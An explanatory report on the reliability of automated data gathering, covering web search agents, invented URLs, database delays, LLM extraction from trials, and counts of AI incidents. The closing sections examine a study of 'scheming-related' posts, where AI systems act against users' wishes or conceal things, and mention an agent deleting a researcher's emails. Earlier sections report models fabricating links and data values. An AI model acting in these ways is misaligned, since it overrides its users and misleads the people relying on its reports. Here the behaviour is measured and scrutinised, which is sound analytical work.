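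Agents also tend to guess an answer before they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of agents' search queries started from the model's own guesses rather than from pages it had retrieved. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, every model tested used it less than a third of the time. On 335 new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on an older test, although people needed about the same effort for both.

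### Old articles with new dates

In September 2008, Google's news crawler found a story headed "UAL Files for Bankruptcy" on the website of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*. The story was about the 2002 bankruptcy of UAL, the parent company of United Airlines. Google's account, *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), says the article had no dateline and the page showed only the date 7 September 2008, so Google News indexed it as new. An analyst firm cited the story in an alert, which Bloomberg distributed (*Everything Old Is New Again*, Columbia Journalism Review). UAL's shares fell by as much as 76% within minutes. They rebounded once the error came to light but still closed 11.2% down, according to *The persistent effects of a false news shock*.

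A page can also have an old date and new contents. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages relevant to 393 forecasting questions, using Google's date filter to exclude pages from after a set date. A language model then checked the text of 38,879 pages and detected information from after that date in 33.2% of them. With DuckDuckGo's date filter, the figure was 34.5%.

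Some sites had updated their pages, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. In other cases the later information was in a sidebar, such as a snippet about a December 2023 launch beside a 2016 article. A few pages had the wrong date, including one marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

Searching year by year, as the Tennessee police pipeline did, is still a good way to find more pages. But the date filter can't establish when an incident happened, so the agent has to take that date from the article's text. A web archive can help with undated articles. If it holds a copy from 2002, the article can't have been first published in 2008.

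### Dead links and invented addresses

If a link in a record doesn't work, either the page has gone or the agent made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. Their test has three steps:

1. A program requests the address. If the server returns an error or doesn't answer, the address counts as dead. The exception is the "forbidden" error, which usually means that the site blocks automated visitors.
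2. For each dead address, the program asks the archive for a copy from any date.
3. If the archive has one, the page was real and has gone. If it has none, the address counts as invented.

Rao and colleagues ran this test on 23,269 addresses that ten models and research agents had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Six of the ten are shown here:

| Model or agent | Addresses | Dead | Dead, no archived copy ("invented") | Dead, archived copy exists |
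|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Across the two research agents and eight models with simple search, 5.4% to 18.5% of web addresses were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as invented. The combined rate of invented addresses was 10.7% for the agents and 4.8% for the models with simple search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the agents' combined rate mostly reflects that one product.

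The test can be wrong in both directions. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented once it goes offline. An invented address can also match something in the archive by chance and count as a real page that has gone offline. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but they also acknowledge that the first kind of error inflates those rates, and the two claims are hard to reconcile.

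The archive is probably less likely to have saved small local sources. A misconduct project that deleted every record with a dead, unarchived link could therefore lose real incidents, mainly from counties that already get little coverage.

Checking the archive for copies of dead addresses gives more convincing evidence about a model's whole output than about a single address. Four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4o, cited about 109 dead addresses in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. It would almost certainly have had copies of some if they had been ordinary pages that later went offline, as it did for about two-thirds of the dead addresses cited by OpenAI Deep Research.

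These models date from 2024 and 2025. In a second test, Rao and colleagues collected 168,021 web addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as they answered experts' questions in 32 fields. Of these, 8.2% were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The addresses came from the search tools' own data, so many of the dead ones probably once led to real pages.

A link-checking tool cut the share of dead addresses in the same three models' final answers from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it. A working link also doesn't prove that the page supports the record. An agent that replaces a dead link with a live one may cite a page it didn't get the value from.

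Genuine links also fail over time. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. A project that stores only links will gradually lose evidence, so projects should save a copy of each page when the agent reads it.

### Events that haven't reached the database yet

Reporting delay affects even ACLED, a conflict database with permanent staff. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded its data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each event in Africa first appeared. They needed repeated copies because ACLED's timestamp changes whenever someone edits a record, so a single download can't show when an event was first added. They excluded large batches of historical records, such as 3,901 old events in South Sudan that ACLED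 added on one day, and countries with very few events.

More than half of the events appeared within two weeks. Counting the historical batches, which the researchers later removed, about 84% had appeared after 20 weeks and about 90% after 100 weeks. The 30 June 2024 download contained 445 events for the week beginning 17 June. By late December, the count for that week had risen to 870.

This is why the latest month always looks calmer than it was. Suppose exactly 100 events occur every week, and they enter a database at this pace:

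| Weeks since the events | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events entered, out of 100 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 77 | 79 | 81 |

The count for the latest four weeks is 230 events (40 + 55 + 65 + 70), compared with 311 (74 + 77 + 79 + 81) for the four weeks before. Violence seems to have fallen by 26%, although it hasn't changed. Four weeks later, the count of 230 will have grown to 311, but the count for the newest four weeks will be 230, so the same false fall will appear again.

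Delays also differ by type of event and by country. Razakason and colleagues estimated the chance that an event not yet in the database would enter it in a given week, allowing that chance to vary with the event's age, its type and conditions in the country. In their estimates, protests entered fastest, while battles and violence against civilians entered slowest. Battles had seemed to enter quickly in the raw data, possibly because many took place in countries such as Sudan, where events tend to enter early.

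In Sudan, most events entered the dataset within about five weeks, while in Cameroon the chance of entry peaked around week 13. In both countries, events with more deaths generally entered sooner. By the study's estimates, the rate of entry was about 19% higher in democracies than in closed autocracies, and about 19% lower in autocracies that hold elections than in closed ones. Events also tended to enter sooner where governments censored less.

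The newest weeks therefore overrepresent protests and deadly events, and underrepresent Cameroon compared with Sudan. Statisticians can correct for delay by nowcasting, which divides each week's count by the share that has usually arrived by that age. In the example, 40 ÷ 0.40 gives the true 100. But applying Sudan's delays to Cameroon would leave Cameroon's estimate too low. Razakason and colleagues don't provide a correction, and their study can't cover events that never enter the database.

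An agent that compiles events from the web faces two further delays, because a newspaper has to publish the story and a search engine then has to list it. A campaign group can measure the total delay only by repeating the same search and keeping a dated copy of each result.

### First reports, corrections and the dates a record needs

Early death tolls often change, sometimes downwards. After an earthquake in Cebu, Philippines, officials cut the toll from 72 to 68. Manila Bulletin's *Validation reduces Cebu quake death toll to 68* (2025) reports that earlier tolls had fallen because local lists repeated names or included people who turned out to be alive. Buncombe County in North Carolina reported 72 deaths from Hurricane Helene in October 2024, then deferred to a state count of 42, according to ABC News' *North Carolina county surrounding Asheville overcounted Helene deaths*.

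A dataset can keep an error that its source corrected within minutes. The GDELT Project's *Discerning Certainty Amidst Chaos* describes a CNN article from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that gave the number of confirmed cases, 4,610, as the death toll, while a box on the same page gave 106 deaths. CNN corrected the article after about 15 minutes. An agent that read the page before then and never returned would have kept the wrong figure.

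A copy of a database can also go out of date. ACLED overwrites death tolls and locations when new information arrives, and deletes events that it has merged or disqualified. ACLED (2023) sets no limit on how far back these changes can go. Anyone who downloads only each new week's events will miss all of these changes. To keep a copy current, a project has to store ACLED's event numbers, replace the records that have changed and remove those on ACLED's list of deletions. Similar problems can affect the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which writes an incident's metadata when it adds the incident. They can also affect tables drawn from scientific papers that journals later retract.

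A train collision in Spain on 28 October 2026 shows why a record needs to include when a figure was published as well as when the event happened. The next day, the president of the regional government announced 69 deaths. At about 5 p.m., the national accident investigation authority published a figure of 74, which several Spanish media outlets repeated. The authority then corrected it to 69, according to Xinhua's *Death toll of Spain train collision revised to 69* (2026). Euronews' *All 69 victims of last week's train crash in central Spain identified* (2026) reports that officials had identified all 69 victims by 3 November.

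Between the publication of 74 and its correction, an agent told to prefer the newest figure would have recorded 74. So might one told to prefer a national authority. A record made in that interval should store:

| Field | Value | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | 28 October 2026 | Without it, an article from November could look like news of another collision |
| Publication date and time | 29 October, about 5 p.m. | All three figures came out on the same day, so the date alone can't put them in order |
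| Retrieval date and time | 29 October, 5:05 p.m. (invented) | It shows that the agent read the page before the correction |
| Revision history | 74 changed to 69 after the authority corrected its figure | It explains why an older copy of the dataset has a different total |

The times need a time zone. Xinhua's article has a Madrid dateline of 29 October, but the page shows 2:13 a.m. on 30 October, apparently in Beijing time.

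The revision history should also give the reason for each change, because a lower figure doesn't always mean the earlier one was wrong. Truthout's *Pentagon Quietly Revises Death Count of US Troops in Iran War* reports that the Pentagon lowered its count from 18 deaths to 14. Three officials said the four deaths no longer counted because they happened after the April ceasefire. A campaign group that counts every US soldier killed, before or after the ceasefire, should keep those four in its table.

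## How reliable is automated extraction from scientific papers?

Extraction from scientific papers is easier to test than extraction from news stories about events such as train crashes, because published papers change far less often. Researchers can ask a person and a model to extract the same fields from the same paper, then check every answer against the text. They don't have to find the events first or guess how many are missing.

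Most tests of automated extraction come from medicine. A systematic review gathers all the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents deaths, and a meta-analysis combines their results into a single estimate. Gartlehner (2025) notes in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* that Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Researchers can compare a model's output with this human standard, which event coding often lacks.

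### One trial report and its fields

Gartlehner gives the example of a trial of bimekizumab, a psoriasis drug. A reviewer needs its registry number (NCT02905006), the size of each group, the participants' age and sex, and the results for each outcome. When asked for the number of women, a model answered 17 on placebo, 19 on the 64 mg dose and 11 on the 160 mg dose. The paper gave the size of each group and the percentage of men, and the model worked out the number of women by subtraction. A check that searches the paper for each extracted number would reject these values, even though the method is sound.

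Outcomes are harder to extract because one paper may report the same outcome many times. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment as planned. A trial with four groups, two time points and both analyses has 16 results for a single outcome, and the reviewer may want only two of them. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an agent pipeline for systematic reviews and lists its known failures, which include confusing the two analyses, reading the wrong table and misidentifying the main outcome. The pipeline also can't reliably read figures, supplementary files or complex tables that run over several pages.

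### People and models on the same papers

Programs for extracting data from scientific papers existed before language models. They usually needed large sets of labelled examples, and most had trouble with tables and figures. According to Gartlehner's summary, they extracted 69% to 90% of values correctly from full papers.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison between people and language models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is another, and it tested a system called otto-SR.

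| | Gartlehner and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 63 studies in 6 reviews under way | 495 studies in 7 existing reviews |
| Values extracted | 9,341 | 4,495 |
| Automated method | Claude extracts, then a person checks | A model extracts alone |
| Accuracy of that method | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy of people without AI | 89.0% | 79.7% |
| Who settled disputed values | Blinded adjudicators | Blinded adjudicators |

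Gartlehner and colleagues tested Claude together with a person who checked its work, so their results don't show how often Claude was wrong before the check. The 2-point advantage is small. Major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, were about equally common with Claude (2.5%) and without it (2.7%). The time saved was a clearer gain, with a median of 41 minutes per study, but not every review went faster. For studies of nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery, the median was 85 minutes with Claude and 60 without.

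Both accuracy figures are probably a little too high, because a mistake made by both methods would have counted as correct. The adjudicators checked the papers only where the two methods gave different answers, which was 22.8% of the values.

Cao and colleagues found a much larger gap, of more than 13 points. The difference between the studies comes mostly from the people, who scored 89.0% in one and 79.7% in the other, while the two automated methods scored within about 2 points of each other. Different fields, stricter scoring or less experienced extractors could each explain why the people's scores differed. Whether a model beats people therefore depends heavily on which people and which fields are tested.

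The otto-SR system extracted data with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, according to *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, so a current model would probably do better. The developers had not released the system publicly as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to update 12 Cochrane reviews, and it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. After people verified the output, pooled results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Those changes could come from the added studies as much as from better extraction.

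*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. The test covered 48 fields per study, 384 in all. Two medical students prepared the reference answers, and an orthopaedic resident verified them and then graded the models' output without blinding. Both models were fully right in 315 fields (82%).

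The study reports that at least one model was fully right in 95.1% of fields, but its detailed counts add up to only 339 fields, or 88.3%. The difference matters to anyone who plans to run two models and check only their disagreements. In 24 fields, one model was fully right and the other wasn't, so a comparison would expose the error. In the other 45, neither was fully right, and if both gave the same faulty answer, the comparison would miss it.

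### Why the choice of fields matters

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, had three models from 2024 extract data from the 36 studies behind a Japanese sepsis guideline. For background, such as the study design and who could take part, 81.6% to 92.4% of answers were free of errors, depending on the model. For outcomes, such as the number of deaths in each group, 27.8% to 80.7% were. The true gap between the two may be wider, because a background answer counted as free of errors if about 80% of the information was right.

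The models' answers also varied between runs. Oami and colleagues ran each extraction three times, and a model's answers about outcomes matched between sessions only 44.8% to 65.6% of the time. A project that reran such a model on the same papers could publish a different table.

A model can also average well across fields and still do very badly on one. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, a model averaged 92.0% across 23 fields from studies of COVID-19, but scored 57.6% on the time between infection and joining the study. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health-economics test with a lower average of 72.9%, about a quarter of the cost figures were wrong, and costs are often what readers of health-economics reviews want to know.

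An extraction tool can score perfectly when the fields are easy to fill in. A trial by Ishikane and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for a tool built on OpenAI's o3. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, object that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in fields such as theme, time and place. A reader could have filled in all of these fields from the abstract, and none explicitly required a numerical result.

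### Four kinds of error

Gartlehner's breakdown of the errors in the 9,341 values shows that people and models fail in similar proportions. The examples are invented.

| Error | Example | With Claude | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed value | The paper gives the number of deaths, but the cell is blank | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Misallocated value | Deaths on placebo appear under the drug | 1.8% | 1.9% |
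| Wrong calculation | 42 people minus 25 men gives 27 women | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated value | The cell has a number the paper doesn't contain | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The study also reports 99.2% precision for the method with Claude. That seems inconsistent with this breakdown, in which 3.3% of values were misallocated, miscalculated or fabricated.

Omitted values are the most common error in both methods, and they are easier to spot than incorrect values because they leave a blank. Oami and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error for outcomes. In the first session, ChatGPT-4o made 77 outcome errors with the basic prompt, 62 of which were omissions.

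**Numbers from the wrong group or time point** are more dangerous because the number does appear in the paper. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a cancer trial that reported results separately by patients' levels of a tumour protein. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the trial paper once and filled in a 12-row table. Eight rows contained at least one error, and two were missing. When agents using the same model reread the paper and corrected their first values, they got the whole table right. This was one trial, chosen to show why a single reading fails, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

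**Wrong units** don't have their own category in either study. A hospital stay of 48 hours entered as 48 days is easy to spot, but a confusion between two measures of spread is not. The standard deviation describes how much individual people differ, while the standard error describes the uncertainty of their average:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of people)

In a group of 100, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. Meta-analyses usually weight each study by one over the square of its standard error. If someone enters the standard error in the column for the standard deviation, the study looks ten times as precise as it is and gets about 100 times the weight it should.

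Invented values are rarer. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found seven invented values, or 4% of the data that two AI tools extracted. In an earlier test by Gartlehner's team, Claude made six errors in 160 values. The only major error was made-up data for a whole treatment group.

### How two wrong fields can reverse a result

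Suppose a review pools five trials of a drug and extracts 20 fields from each, 100 in all. The largest trial has 2,000 people in each group, and 200 die on the drug and 260 on placebo. The other four trials each have 100 people per group, with 11 deaths on the drug and 10 on placebo.

The risk ratio is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on placebo, so a value below 1 favours the drug. Because the two groups in each trial are the same size, a standard method (Mantel-Haenszel) gives the same ratio as adding up the deaths:

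| Data in the pool | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | Risk ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 244 of 2,400 | 300 of 2,400 | 0.81 (0.69 to 0.95) |
| Largest trial's deaths swapped | 304 of 2,400 | 240 of 2,400 | 1.27 (1.08 to 1.49) |
| Largest trial counted twice | 444 of 4,400 | 560 of 4,400 | 0.79 (0.71 to 0.89) |
| Largest trial removed | 44 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 1.10 (0.73 to 1.65) |

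The swap affects two fields, so 98% are still right. But the drug now appears to raise the death rate by 27% instead of lowering it by 19%. The same swap in one of the small trials would hardly change the result. Field accuracy gives both swaps equal weight, and it gives a misspelt journal name the same weight as a wrong death count.

In the third row, the program treats two papers on the same trial as separate trials, which makes the result look more certain without adding any patients. Trials commonly have more than one paper. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* used 10 trials from one review, and those trials had produced 22 publications. Keeping only one paper per trial can lose data, because a later paper may report longer follow-up or an outcome that the first left out. Reviewers have to group the papers by trial, usually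 by registry number, and then choose which paper supplies each value.

The last row applies if the journal retracts the largest trial, meaning it withdraws the paper as unreliable. The evidence for the drug then disappears. No extraction test can detect this, because the extracted values still match the paper, and a PDF saved before the retraction won't show the notice. The project has to check each paper's status again just before it publishes, and it can remove a retracted trial cleanly only if every value is linked to its paper.

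### The objection that people also make mistakes

People make many errors in this work. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, had 100 participants extract figures on side effects from published trials. The error rate per study, rather than per value, was 64.7% for drug trials and 59.9% for trials of other treatments. The rates were still 44.9% and 39.5% after cross-checking against a second person's work. It would be unreasonable to reject a model for a 7% error rate per value and then give the work to one person.

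Still, the objection is a better argument for using models with people than for using them alone. In a pilot with only two participants, described in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, experts who saw a model's answers got 85% of extractions right, compared with 80% without them, and took 27% less time. People and models also tend to make different mistakes. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a person and a model on ultrasound reports. When the person made a mistake, they had usually understood the report but entered it wrongly, for example by failing to split a three-part measurement across three fields. The model did well on dates and numbers but worse on fields that needed interpretation.

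A model's mistakes may also distort a pooled result more than the same number of human mistakes. If a model misinterprets a data field, it can repeat the error in every paper, pushing the pooled result in one direction. Slips by several people are more likely to partly cancel out.

Reliability may also depend on whether the model or the person does the extraction. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, the model extracted the data and a person checked it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tried the reverse, using a model to check human work that contained planted errors. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells in which the researchers had swapped rows or columns, and cited page numbers for the misplaced values. A page number supplied by a model is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked the value.

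Better evidence may come from Cochrane, which is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with its own review teams. It planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

### What carries over to news events

Models probably make similar errors when they extract data from news reports. In a round-up of five attacks, a model can assign the deaths from one attack to another, just as it can confuse the placebo and drug groups in a trial. Omissions are the main weakness in both kinds of work. A misconduct project should therefore measure accuracy on the number of injured separately from accuracy on easy fields such as the county, and take most care over the few records that make up most of its total.

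These accuracy figures don't apply to datasets of incidents compiled from news reports. The 93.1% score was measured on papers that somebody had already selected, so it doesn't reflect incidents that an agent never finds. Trials also usually have a registry number that links the papers about them. Newspapers share no such identifier for a police beating, which makes it harder to tell whether two articles describe the same one.

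The standard of truth also differs between scientific papers and news reports. If two extractors disagree about a trial, an adjudicator can usually check the paper to settle what it reports, but rereading two newspaper articles that give different death tolls won't show which, if either, is correct.

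## How far can counts of AI incidents be trusted?

News reports about an AI failure have no shared identifier either. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union and California had AI-specific rules requiring companies to report such failures, with New York's due in 2027, and none of these laws makes the reports public. Anyone who counts AI incidents has to work from news articles, social media posts or documents that companies choose to publish, and language models now do much of the sorting.

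### How the OECD turns news into records

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps, as they stood in September 2025:

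1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. The monitor takes the clusters tagged with AI terms, such as "facial recognition".
2. GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
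3. The two models classify each article in the same way, this time from its text. If the articles' labels differ from the cluster's, the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rank in their own countries.
5. A program finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new record.

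The description mentions no human reviewer. The OECD says it "does not independently verify" the accuracy, completeness or validity of third-party information in the monitor, and warns users to expect errors and omissions.

The OECD monitor receives about 1,000 AI-related clusters each day. Its description gives two figures for how many become incidents or hazards: around 10 a day and an average of 30 a day. The second looks closer to the truth. The monitor held 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, around May 2026, and the OECD site showed about 16,358 in July.

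The base rate is low with either figure, so even a small error rate can make a large share of the accepted records wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clusters belong in the monitor. The models accept all 10, but they also wrongly accept 1% of the other 990, which adds about 10 false positives. The models judge about 99% of the clusters correctly, yet only about half of the clusters they accept belong in the monitor, a precision of 50%. A second model and a vote among articles should remove many false positives, but two models from the same company will probably share some mistakes.

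The monitor can also count one incident several times because of its four-day window. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, and the comparison in step 5 won't catch all of them. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, they found 77 matching records for 2025. After they removed repeats and articles about general patterns, three cases remained.

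A hazard may not be an event in the ordinary sense. In July 2026, for example, the hazards recorded by the monitor included an open letter in which economists and technology leaders warned of job losses from AI. Of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 5,312 were hazards, so quoting the full total as "AI incidents" overstates the number of incidents by more than half.

The method has probably changed since September 2025. In the OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), the model's explanation for one article uses the label "Complementary Information", which isn't among the three categories in the published method. Its explanation for another article on the same story classifies the event as a hazard. Earlier, in November 2024, the OECD replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models and began relabelling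 its older records to match. If a chart spans either change, a rise or fall in the count may come from the new method rather than from a change in actual incidents.

### Who labels the AI Incident Database?

People submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which describe a distinct incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents there, compared with 9,218 in the OECD monitor, excluding hazards. Editing makes repeats less common, but coverage depends on what a small group happens to read. Named contributors numbering 123 made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

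Growth in this database is also hard to interpret. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 new incident numbers for February to April 2026, and the next roundup reports 148 for May to July. This 36% rise in additions can't be read as an equal rise in incidents because, as Atherton notes, the records don't all describe events from the months in which editors added them.

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses language models to label the database's incidents by type of risk, cause and severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design, in which Claude Sonnet first summarises the reports of each incident and classifies the risk. In a second pass, it rates the severity of the harm without seeing the reports' commentary, because the commentary had led to mistakes. In spot checks, roughly 20% of severity ratings differed from a human's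 by one or two points. Mylius advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative until further testing.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a newer test, in which two experts and eight models labelled the same 10 incidents. The study measured agreement on severity with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for scores that have an order:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

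Because the formula squares the gaps, a one-point disagreement counts as 1 and a four-point disagreement as 16. The two experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31. Several models did at least as well, but 0.31 is a low standard. The comparison also slightly favoured the models, because MIT scored them against labels the experts had settled by discussion, which should contain fewer mistakes than either expert's first answers.

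Four of the eight models agreed with the experts on the EU AI Act's risk levels less than chance would predict. After the researchers revised the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as much as they agreed with each other on every set of labels. But the researchers had developed the new prompt on the same 10 incidents, so the result doesn't show that it would work on others. MIT plans a larger study with separate test incidents. The 2026 *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have already used the tracker's output.

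### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

News-based databases miss many failures too small for reporters to cover. In a 2026 study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X for such failures. They looked for signs of scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers didn't intend. They collected posts that named an AI product, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

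| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening by a cheap model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Incidents after merging repeats | 698 |

The researchers told the screening model to keep anything doubtful and Opus to choose the lower score when unsure. Under the scoring rules, a 5 means that a post clearly shows the AI acting against someone's wishes or concealing something, and that an ordinary malfunction is the less likely explanation. A post can still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is doubtful.

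Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. If Opus scored every incident one point too high, the correct total would be 182.

The category is also wider than the word "scheming" suggests. An agent that openly ignores an instruction counts as "scheming-related" even if it conceals nothing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any single incident, and that poor understanding of instructions could explain many cases.

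To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and nine models rated each post three times. The experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.70. Opus agreed best with the experts' combined ratings, at 0.77, and its repeated scores were nearly identical. As in the MIT test, combined ratings are easier to match than one person's.

A high weighted kappa is also weak evidence that a count based on a cut-off score is accurate. The formula barely penalizes a score of 4 that should be a 5, but in this dataset that error determines whether a post is counted.

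Agreement between the experts and the models also can't show that an incident happened, because both judged the same screenshots and a convincing fake could fool both. The study filters out jokes, scams and promotional posts, and suggests contacting the people who posted as a further safeguard.

### How many of the 895 could be false?

Nearly all of the 183,420 screened posts were irrelevant, so the number of false positives is roughly 183,420 times the rate at which Opus wrongly accepts an irrelevant post:

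| Irrelevant posts wrongly accepted | False positives among the 895 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 92 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 80% |
| 0.2% | 367 | 59% |
| 0.3% | 550 | 39% |

An error rate of one in a thousand would make a fifth of the accepted posts wrong here, although such a rate would normally seem excellent. At three in a thousand, most of the accepted posts would be wrong.

The 52-post test is far too small to tell these rates apart. Even if all 52 posts had been irrelevant and Opus had rejected every one, the test couldn't have ruled out an error rate of 5.6%, which would produce a perfect result one time in twenty (0.944⁵² ≈ 0.05). At that rate, Opus would have wrongly accepted more than 10,000 posts. To rule out even a 0.1% rate with the same confidence, Opus would have to reject about 3,000 irrelevant posts without a mistake. The real test was weaker still, because some of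 the 52 posts were chosen as examples of scheming-related behaviour.

The study's results limit Opus's false-positive rate more tightly than its test does. Opus accepted only 895 posts, so its overall false-positive rate can't have exceeded 0.49%. In the first month, it accepted only about 0.2% of the 31,159 posts it screened, so the rate that month was no higher. If the rate was constant, at least half of the 895 accepted posts met the scoring rules.

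### Can false positives explain the rise?

The study's most quoted finding is a 4.9-fold increase in monthly incidents between the first and last months. False positives from a constant error rate can't explain this increase, because they would grow only as fast as the number of screened posts. The last two rows of the table show the calculation for an error rate of 0.1%, assuming that no false positives merged with one another.

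| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents counted | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| False positives at 0.1% | 31 | 53 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents left without them | 34 | 266 | 7.8-fold |

The same number of errors each month would make the growth look smaller than it was, because the errors make up nearly half of the first month's count but only a sixth of the last month's.

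The error rate may not have been constant, however. It would have had to triple, from about 0.2% to 0.6%, for false positives alone to explain the whole rise, but a smaller increase could explain part of it. During the study, more people began using agents that can change files and send emails. When such an agent makes an ordinary mistake, the result can look much more like disobedience than a chatbot's wrong answer does. The 52-post test didn't compare error rates between months, so it can't show whether the rate rose.

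A change in users and tools could also raise the count, even if every incident were classified correctly. The computer scientist Cal Newport made this argument in a podcast episode on 2 April (*AI Reality Check*, 2026), after *The Guardian* covered the study. He pointed out that the sharp rise began in late January, when OpenClaw, a free tool for building agents, was publicly launched. People gave home-made agents access to their computers, the agents caused damage, and posts about it drew a lot of attention. On this view, the count rose because of the launch of one product.

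The timing partly supports Newport. The study counted about 2 incidents a day in the first month, fewer than 4 a day over the next 88 days (314 incidents), and about 10 a day in the last month. Most of the rise therefore came late, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues date OpenClaw's release to November 2025 and list several other new models and tools from the same months.

Newport's explanation of the highest peak is weaker. He attributed it to many posts about one case, the deletion of a Meta safety researcher's emails, but deduplication had already reduced those posts to a single incident, so they can't have inflated the total of 698. The case could still have encouraged other people to post about their own mishaps. Newport also described all the examples in *The Guardian*'s article as OpenClaw cases, but the study includes many incidents with products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

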